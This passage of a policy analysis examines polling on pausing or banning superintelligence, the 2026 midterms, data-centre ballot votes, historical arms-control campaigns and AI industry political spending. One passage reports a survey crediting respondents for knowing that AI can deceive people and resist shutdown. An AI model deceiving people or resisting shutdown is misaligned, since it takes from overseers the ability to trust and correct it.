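| Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters, published 9 September 2026 | Pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against | Progressive firm, progressive bill |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | Its report makes a case for standards |
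| The same survey | The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards | As above |
| Verasight, 1,509 adults, 30 July–4 August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against | None apparent |
| Bryson Gillette, the 2025 survey | An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% for | Sponsor campaigns for a ban |
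| Public First (pollster) for Politico, 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause or continue developing more advanced AI | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | None apparent |
| CBS News and YouGov, 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | How fast AI should develop | Most would slow it but not stop it | None apparent |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | None apparent |
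| Demand Progress, voters, published October 2025 | More government oversight, even if progress slows | 57% for | Group campaigns for regulation |
| Quinnipiac University | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% for | None apparent |

### Why the results are so far apart

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows most clearly how much the alternative matters. Respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was therefore two-thirds lower when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for banning a local data centre also fell, though less sharply, from 57% if it came with no AI rules to 38% if it came with safeguards.

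The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of rules more than asking for a prohibition. That is probably true of many of them, but its comparison put the ban at a disadvantage. The standards option included guardrails to stop people using AI to make bioweapons or evade human control. Anyone who believed those guardrails would work had little reason left to want a ban. Scher and colleagues want one because they think developers can't yet provide such guardrails. The ban in the poll also covered everything more powerful than the AI of June 2026, which would include the next version of an ordinary chatbot. Congress could also adopt both standards and a ban, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, and more than 21% of voters might well support that combination.

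People sometimes approve of contradictory policies when asked about each one separately. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least 37% must have supported both, even though development can't continue slowly and be paused at the same time. These people probably wanted more caution in general and hadn't settled on a policy.

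Part of the gap between 68% support for the Sanders–Casar proposal and 48% for Politico's pause comes from people who said they didn't know. About 7% of Data for Progress's respondents took neither side, compared with 22% of Politico's. Among people who took a side, support was 73% and 61%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Data for Progress polled only likely voters, while Politico's sample included people who hadn't voted in 2024. Those nonvoters must have been unusually unsure, because only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters said they didn't know.

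Pollsters also differ in what they tell people first. Verasight began its question by telling people that "some experts" had proposed a pause, and gave no argument against one. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey described superhuman AI at some length, including the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks". But everyone in the survey read it, so we can't tell how many would have answered differently without it.

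Hearing about the danger doesn't always lead people to support a pause, however. Less than half were in favour in a Public First poll for Politico, taken just after several current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, so at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. Even people who expect extinction may have other priorities. In a poll described in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues.

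A question about a particular bill is more concrete, but it usually leaves out much of what the bill would do. Some of the 68% might change their minds if they learned about the Sanders–Casar bill's prison sentences or who wrote it. The bill's 63% support among Republicans is remarkable if Data for Progress named Sanders in the question. If it didn't, some of that support could disappear once Republican politicians start calling it his bill.

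Who would be in charge may matter too. The Quinnipiac and Demand Progress questions both mentioned slower progress, but "independent" standards did 29 points better than government oversight. The dates and samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap fits with the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which international scientific organisations were people's first choice to decide how AI develops, narrowly ahead of national regulators. That could help a treaty with a scientific inspectorate. Cooperation between governments appeals less. Only 55% of the AI Policy Institute's voters supported coordinating safety standards with allies, while 26% were opposed. A ban would require coordinating with China as well.

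Sponsorship doesn't explain most of the differences between the polls. Demand Progress, which campaigns for regulation, got a lower figure than Quinnipiac, and the Future of Life Institute's 64% for a pause is slightly below Verasight's 67%. Advocates' polls still deserve more suspicion, because advocates can choose favourable wording and publish only the results they like.

These opinions aren't very settled either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed the same 1,241 Americans in February–March and again in June–July. The correlation between their two answers on how AI would affect the country was 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%. Most people have probably thought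 less about superintelligence than about nearby data centres, so their views on a ban could shift at least as easily.

### Party, age and knowledge of AI

Democrats are keener on limits than Republicans, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the question.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build smarter-than-human AI until it can be controlled (June 2026) | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
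| Support the Sanders–Casar proposal (September 2026) | 72% | 63% | 9 points |
| Pause AI development, by 2024 vote (September 2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center had already found a 22-point gap between the parties on regulation by July, and a 24-point gap in the spring, so the wider gap in the later September polls doesn't necessarily mean that the parties drew apart as Trump attacked calls for a slowdown. Annenberg asked people to judge what a Republican government had done, which is easy to answer along party lines, whereas people can agree that companies should control what they build without criticising Trump. Even on the pause, where Republican support was lowest, slightly more Trump voters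 wanted to pause than to continue (44% to 40%).

Surveys conflict on how concern about AI varies with age. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over.

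The polls differ in their methods as well as their questions. AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit their panels by random selection, while the AI Policy Institute used panels that people sign up for themselves. In 2024, the Pew Research Center warned that sign-up panels can be especially misleading about young adults, some of whom click through surveys carelessly or lie about who they are. Annenberg also found young adults more pessimistic, with 47% of those under 30 expecting AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30% of people 65 and over.

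Gallup (2026) also reports that young adults have become more sceptical of AI this year. On balance, young people are probably at least as worried about AI as older people, but they aren't necessarily the strongest supporters of a ban. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, the people who wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed were older than average.

That survey also tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, compared with 49% of low scorers. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so high scorers knew about some of the dangers. That makes the result less surprising, and weaker evidence that informed people agree with campaigners. People who work in AI were much less cautious, and 52% supported unrestricted development.

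Wanting superintelligence banned is also different from disliking AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 49.5% of American adults disagreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Regular users also tend to favor regulation. Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, slightly below the 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

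### What changes when China comes up

Most of these polls don't mention that a ban would need China's agreement. Even a question about a global ban can be unclear about who would obey. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked people how far they agreed with a worldwide ban on data centres big enough to train smarter-than-human AI. The researchers averaged the answers with those to two other questions, including one on banning sentient robots, so a high average might partly reflect unease about machines with feelings.

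Americans generally want their country to stay ahead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports on a survey of 2,000 people. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 22% said leading the world in AI was not too important or not at all important. CBS found that most people wanted AI to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. They could have both if China slowed down too, so many of them might accept a joint ban but reject one that bound only Americans.

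However, keeping AI under human control matters to more people than competition does. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, came closest to testing whether the threat of China changes people's minds. It asked Americans what kind of AI policy they preferred, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

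A 14-point shift could decide whether a ban has majority support. If the same argument moved 14 points from supporters to opponents, the Sanders–Casar proposal would still lead 54% to 39%, but Politico's pause would trail 34% to 45%. This is only a rough guide, because the project measured support for speed rather than opposition to a ban. People who answer the same question again right after a warning about China may also guess which answer the pollster wants.

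No known randomized experiment adds "even if China continues" or "if China also agrees" to a question about banning superintelligence, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest precedent is an experiment about an arms race with China, part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, ran the survey and registered its analysis plan in advance (Center for the Governance of AI (2019) describes the method). The Center's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes that anyone warning of the dangers also has to explain the policy trade-offs. The experiment did not ask about a ban, and it took place four years before ChatGPT was released.

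Pollsters could easily run the missing experiment by dividing 2,000 people at random into three groups and asking all of them about an American ban. One group would hear nothing about China, another would hear that China was still developing superintelligence, and the third would hear that China had agreed to stop and let inspectors in. With about 670 people in each group, a six-point difference between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. Mentioning inspectors would matter because only 4% of people surveyed by America's New Majority Project had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply.

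### Opinion in other countries

Outside the United States, pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general, so there are fewer results to compare. Britain is the main exception. In January 2025, YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, and 60% supported a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI. ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, so the result warrants the same caution as advocates' polls in America.

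Polls in the European Union and India provide less evidence about support for a ban. In a European Commission survey published in 2025, 84% of Europeans said that AI at work needs careful management, but more than 60% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively. These answers show support for regulating useful tools, which the EU's AI Act already does. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Indians might therefore see less need for an international ban, though Pew didn't ask about one.

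*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. A government whose public fears AI might therefore find it easier to win support for military AI than for a ban.

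Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, which probably exaggerates the difference.

The *Survey* by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that 80% of the students it polled at elite Chinese universities thought AI would do more good than harm. As a group, they ranked AI lowest among possible threats to humanity's existence. Only 31% wanted government regulation, 6% didn't, and nearly two-thirds took neither side, although the foundation reports this as strong support. Some of these students may one day advise the government or build its AI, but they are not typical of the public.

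It is also hard to know how frankly people in China answer surveys. Researchers sometimes use a list experiment, which lets people agree with a sensitive statement without having to admit it. They give half the sample a list of harmless statements, give the other half the same list plus the sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages is an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement. When Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in research published in 2024, they found that between 50% and 70% of people supported the Communist Party, compared with more than 90% when asked directly.

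AI is a less dangerous subject than the party, but the government promotes it heavily, so people may hesitate to criticise AI. Calling for regulation is safer because the state already regulates AI. A student who calls for regulation may not want a limit that the government has never proposed, let alone foreign inspectors to enforce it.

Optimism about AI needn't turn into opposition to a ban, though, since a ban on superintelligence would leave most everyday uses of AI alone.

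## Does public support turn into votes and policy?

American polls show a good deal of sympathy for a ban on superintelligence, but politicians also have to guess how many people would change their vote over it. That depends partly on what political scientists call salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues.

In the September poll, 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar proposal and 25% opposed it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of supporters would desert a candidate who opposed the bill, and 5% of opponents would desert one who supported it. Out of 10,000 voters, a candidate would lose 68 by opposing the bill and 125 by supporting it. Opposing it would be safer, even though supporters outnumber opponents by almost three to one. If 2% of supporters cared that much, a candidate would lose 136 votes by opposing the bill, and supporting it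 would be safer. A tiny change in how much people care could therefore change which position is safer, even if support and opposition in the polls stayed the same.

### How much AI mattered in November 2026

Very few Americans name AI as a top issue unprompted. Gallup (2026) asked people every month from January to July to name the country's most important problem. Computers and technology accounted for 1% of answers in April and less than 1% in the other months. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, cited in the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

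More people call AI important when they rate issues one at a time. In the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, but it ranked 11th of 16 issues. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

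These results don't conflict, because a voter can call any number of issues crucial. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that roughly nine in ten voters considered government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. A September poll by Emerson does suggest that AI ranked higher. NDTV's *US Midterms* reports that it put AI regulation among the most important issues it tested, alongside jobs and the war with Iran. But Gallup's October poll ranked AI and data centres 10th of 11 issues, according to the Cato Institute.

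Most voters expect AI to do more harm than good, although the size of that majority is uncertain. NBC's national figure is two-thirds (NDTV Profit, 2026). The Cato Institute gives 58% for Ohio, 56% for Texas and 55% for Mississippi. In an October poll for ABC and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The lower figures are probably more accurate, since they are similar to each other.

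Politicians also act on what they think voters care about. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April and found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. The midterms have probably raised that number.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other totals differ mostly because of timing. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 33 victories while some places were still counting, and *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's figure of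 46 out of 47 for the whole year.

Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* that about 266,000 people voted on these measures and 77% chose limits. More than 100 million Americans usually vote in a midterm, so only about one voter in 400 voted on a measure. These voters lived in places where the issue was already contentious enough to reach the ballot, often through a citizens' petition. But their views seem to have been fairly typical of voters nationally, since 76% of voters in NBC's national exit poll opposed a new data centre in their own community.

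Many of the data center measures were milder than headlines suggested. The most common type capped a site's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts, and others paused construction temporarily, for example for 180 days. Ohio's bans covered individual cities, such as Urbana and Hubbard, although The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) mentions an "outright ban" in the state. A statewide proposal failed to qualify for the ballot.

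### Did AI decide any races?

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won difficult races. Sherrod Brown took back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had already announced a halt to new permits. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who wanted a federal moratorium. They don't say how many such candidates lost, so the figure can't show whether the position helped.

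Fewer candidates ran on the dangers of AI itself. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won seats in the House. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June after an industry-backed group spent heavily against him. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech, but he did so to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of it.

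The Democrats would probably have won without the opposition to data centres. CBS News (2026) attributes the result mainly to economic frustration and disapproval of Trump. In a survey reported in The Conversation, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue had some effect on votes, but Democratic candidates may also have turned their supporters against data centres.

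Republican voters show most clearly that opposition to data centres has a limited effect on how people vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Opposing data centres is still an easy choice for a politician in either party. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them for it.

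### One coalition or two?

*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) argues that the local votes were mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and don't show support for banning superintelligence. People's own explanations largely support this. When the researchers in The Conversation asked a national sample to explain their opposition, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and not all of them would have had superintelligence in mind. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

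Companies could satisfy many of the neighbours without slowing AI down, by building their own power plants, choosing more remote sites or moving abroad. Moving a data centre to a desert would satisfy someone who voted against it because of the noise, but not someone afraid of superintelligence. The new limits would not prevent dangerous training either, since a site within a 25-megawatt cap could hold about 25,000 H100s, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in under a day. If data centres moved abroad, a ban would also need the consent of more countries.

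On the other hand, people can support the same law for different reasons. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent "a fear and an angst that voters have about being replaced by AI". His organisation wants a coalition of data-centre opponents and people worried about AI, but the CBS finding gives his claim some support. Politicians are already trying to build that coalition. Greg Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), and his co-sponsor Yassamin Ansari used the victory to demand a pause and a permanent ban.

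The campaign against nuclear testing shows how such a coalition can win and then split. In the 1950s and early 1960s, parents worried about radioactive fallout in milk joined people who wanted to stop the nuclear arms race. Their pressure helped to produce the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Once testing moved underground, most of the fallout stopped, and so did much of the public pressure. The United States carried out roughly two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. Cheaper electricity and quieter cooling fans could split the alliance against data centres in the same way. The alliance will probably stay united in support of hearings and safety rules, but it is less likely to survive a vote on a ban.

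### When majorities get their way

Even when a majority cares about an issue, it may not get the policy it wants. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. They used polls to estimate what middle-income and high-income people wanted, and also included the positions of major interest groups. The preferences of middle-income people predicted policy moderately well on their own, but had almost no independent influence once Gilens and Page accounted for high-income people and interest groups. Changes that at least 80% of the public supported happened only about 43% of the time.

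Critics reply that rich and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which the same statistical method badly underestimated the influence of middle-income people. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. On those, the rich got their way only 53% of the time.

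The 43% figure doesn't depend on that dispute, and it matters more for a ban. American government makes large changes difficult, and a ban on superintelligence would be a very large one. Public attention helps somewhat. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared 39 state policies with opinion in each state and found that policy matched the majority only about half the time, but more often on issues the public was paying attention to.

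Voters also change their opinions to follow politicians. Gabriel Lenz (2012) found that voters more often adopt the policies of a politician they already like than switch politicians over a policy. This happens with foreign agreements too. In Pew surveys, around half of Republicans thought free trade agreements were good for the country in 2015, but fewer than a third did by October 2016, after Trump had campaigned against them. Some of the change may reflect a shift in who called themselves Republican, but opinion moved very quickly for an issue the party had debated for decades.

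Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders (2017) tested such cues on several international issues and found that their effect depended on how far the parties had already divided over each one. Voters are less divided over superintelligence than over most issues, so a leader could still move many of them. Republican support for limits might rise sharply if Trump signed an agreement with Xi, or fall just as fast if he called a Democratic president's deal a surrender to China.

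### The nuclear freeze, 1980–84

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest comparison, because it also asked two rival powers to stop together. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote its founding text in 1980. The text called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on both sides. That November, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a freeze. Most of the towns there that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day also backed it, although he was promising a military build-up.

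The nuclear freeze movement grew very quickly. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze that autumn approved it. Support in polls was generally around 70%. But in a 1982 New York Times and CBS poll, most people opposed a freeze if it would leave the Soviet Union stronger, or if either side could break it without detection.

In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes. The Democrats gained 26 seats that November, and in May 1983 the House voted 278 to 149 for a non-binding resolution urging the president to negotiate a freeze. Less than three weeks later, the House released money to develop and test the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Voting for both let members please freeze supporters without looking weak on defence. The Senate set the freeze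 aside by 58 votes to 40 that October. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 states. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze.

Historians disagree about whether the movement achieved anything else. Lawrence Wittner argues that it pushed Reagan towards arms control, and Jeffrey Knopf (1998) finds that it helped bring Reagan's administration into negotiations in 1982. Others credit Reagan's own horror of nuclear weapons, a war scare in 1983, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, when the movement was already fading. The timing suggests that the movement had more influence on whether the government negotiated than on what it eventually signed.

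Supporters of a superintelligence ban are in some ways further behind than the nuclear freeze campaign was. That campaign won referendums on its actual demand, whereas the November 2026 votes were about data centres. Moscow had also publicly proposed a freeze, which Beijing hasn't done for superintelligence. Moscow's proposal wasn't purely an advantage, because Reagan suggested that Soviet agents were manipulating the movement. An American politician could easily make the same accusation about a ban that China endorsed.

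### Public pressure in China

Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but they watch for anger that could turn into protest. In an experiment, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) sent online requests for help to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and a hint that people might act together raised the reply rate by eight to ten percentage points. Protests against Covid restrictions broke out in several cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the rules within weeks, though they were also failing to contain the virus and damaging the economy.

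In China, the public has even slowed a technology that the leadership wanted. In 2009, the agriculture ministry certified two types of genetically modified rice as safe, but it never allowed farmers to grow them commercially, and many observers blame public hostility. In a national survey that Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker published in 2018, 47% of people viewed genetically modified food negatively and 12% positively. About 14% thought such food was a form of bioterrorism against China.

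Chinese people are much more positive about AI, so any anger is more likely to be about lost jobs or a particular product. Officials could respond by restricting driverless taxis, for example, without limiting AI research. Unlike rice, a state superintelligence project also doesn't need willing buyers, and it doesn't need publicity.

Public opinion could also make it harder for China to accept a ban. Jessica Chen Weiss (2014) has shown that Beijing sometimes allows nationalist protests to convince foreign governments that it can't back down. If Chinese people saw a ban as an American attempt to hold their country back, Xi could use their anger to demand better terms, but he might then find it harder to let American inspectors in.

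## How far can the AI industry block a ban?

To stop a ban in the United States, AI companies and their investors would need to keep enough senators on their side. Forty-one senators can block a final vote on a bill, and 34 can defeat a treaty. The companies wouldn't have to change voters' minds about superintelligence, and they and their investors have a great deal of money to spend on influencing senators.

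### What a ban would cost

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put its annual revenue near $70 billion. Investors would therefore be paying about 20 times revenue, which they would do only if they expected revenue to grow far larger. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that such valuations depend on further breakthroughs. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public. Once pension funds own those shares, a ban would cost many ordinary savers money too.

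Spending on data centres is larger still. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. That is more than 2% of US GDP, although some of the money will be spent abroad or on things other than AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Without that investment, the US would have lost less than 92% of its growth, because much of the equipment is imported. JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had accounted for about three-quarters of the rise in the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT appeared.

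The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1982 that business can restrain governments without lobbying, because officials fear the job losses that would follow a policy investors dislike. A president considering a ban would have to expect share prices to fall sharply on the day it was announced.

A ban on superintelligence would leave the companies with products to sell, and it would cut one of their largest costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and training rather than on serving customers. If every rival had to stop at once, each could save the money it spends on that research and training without falling behind. After Congress took cigarette commercials off television and radio in 1971, American cigarette companies similarly spent less on advertising, and their profits rose.

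The comparison with cigarette companies is imperfect because their customers were loyal. An AI company whose best model stopped improving would soon face cheaper models that were nearly as good. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore lose more than Microsoft or Google, which have large businesses outside AI. Nvidia might lose the most, because it earned more than 90% of its revenue from data centres in the quarter to July 2026, and its customers would have much less reason to replace their chips.

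### What the political money bought

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominate. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which is unrelated to the pollster of the same name, wants stricter rules.

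| Network | Prominent backers | Spending on the 2026 elections | Candidates for Congress elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First (political group) | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other Anthropic staff | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

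The totals and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Together the networks spent about $117 million. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million in federal filings for House and Senate races. The larger figure probably includes other spending, such as Leading the Future's $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

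Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related non-profit, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Campaigners for a ban shouldn't count Public First's money as theirs. The group supports regulating an industry that one of its main backers helps to lead, and both networks might oppose a ban if it came close to passing.

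The networks fought their most expensive battle over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favour safety rules spent $19 million for him, including about $15 million from Public First (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg and was the favourite anyway. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

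In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit puts the groups' spending at over $4.1 million, while *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts it at $4.8 million. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". The money didn't save Graham, but Republicans did badly nearly everywhere that night, so her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her.

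By then Leading the Future had also lost $25 million that it had been promised by the Brockmans, who had given only half of their $50 million pledge. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in September that the group had "become so much of a distraction" and that the couple had no plans to give more, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Staff anger after the Bores race led to the decision, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the pressure through internal messages. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't donate again, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

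### Why a high win rate proves little

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but a group could match that record without influencing anyone. A group that backed 34 candidates who were certain to win and 14 with even chances would expect 41 winners even if no voter saw its advertisements.

The group mostly chose safe seats. It spent about $10 million in the general election, little of it on races where the result was in doubt. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The share of safe bets depends heavily on whether one counts contests or spending, since White's figures for AI and cryptocurrency groups combined put it at 61% of contests but only 18% of spending.

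Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group on which Andreessen and his allies modelled Leading the Future, claimed a success rate of about 92% this year. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

However, a low win rate in close races doesn't prove that the money was wasted, because spending on a safe seat can buy a hearing from someone who will be in Congress for years. Common Dreams relays a report that AI donors gave unusually large support to the five Democrats on their party's House commission on AI. One of them, Valerie Foushee, narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in help from a Public First group.

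Money can also discourage politicians who never become targets. In 2024, Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. According to The Argument, this probably made many other candidates hesitate to propose rules for cryptocurrency. A group's win rate doesn't include the bills that politicians decided not to write. But this fear depends on the group's reputation, and Brown won a Senate seat this November despite $64 million of cryptocurrency money against him, which gives other legislators less reason to be afraid.

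Politicians who accept the industry's help don't always support its positions, either. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds become governor-elect of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

These elections were fought over fairly mild regulation. A serious attempt at a ban would probably attract much more money. Suppose a ban would reduce OpenAI's value by 10%, or $140 billion. If $1 billion of lobbying made the ban one percentage point less likely to pass, it would save OpenAI's shareholders $1.4 billion on average. Leading the Future's $54 million is about 1/26,000 of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking.

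### Weakening a law can be enough

The industry has rarely stopped AI legislation completely. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision, backed by much of the industry, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Companies have been better at weakening laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill by Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law by Wiener, endorsed by Anthropic, that mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

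Bores's law followed a similar path. New York's governor signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that left the companies most of their freedom and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

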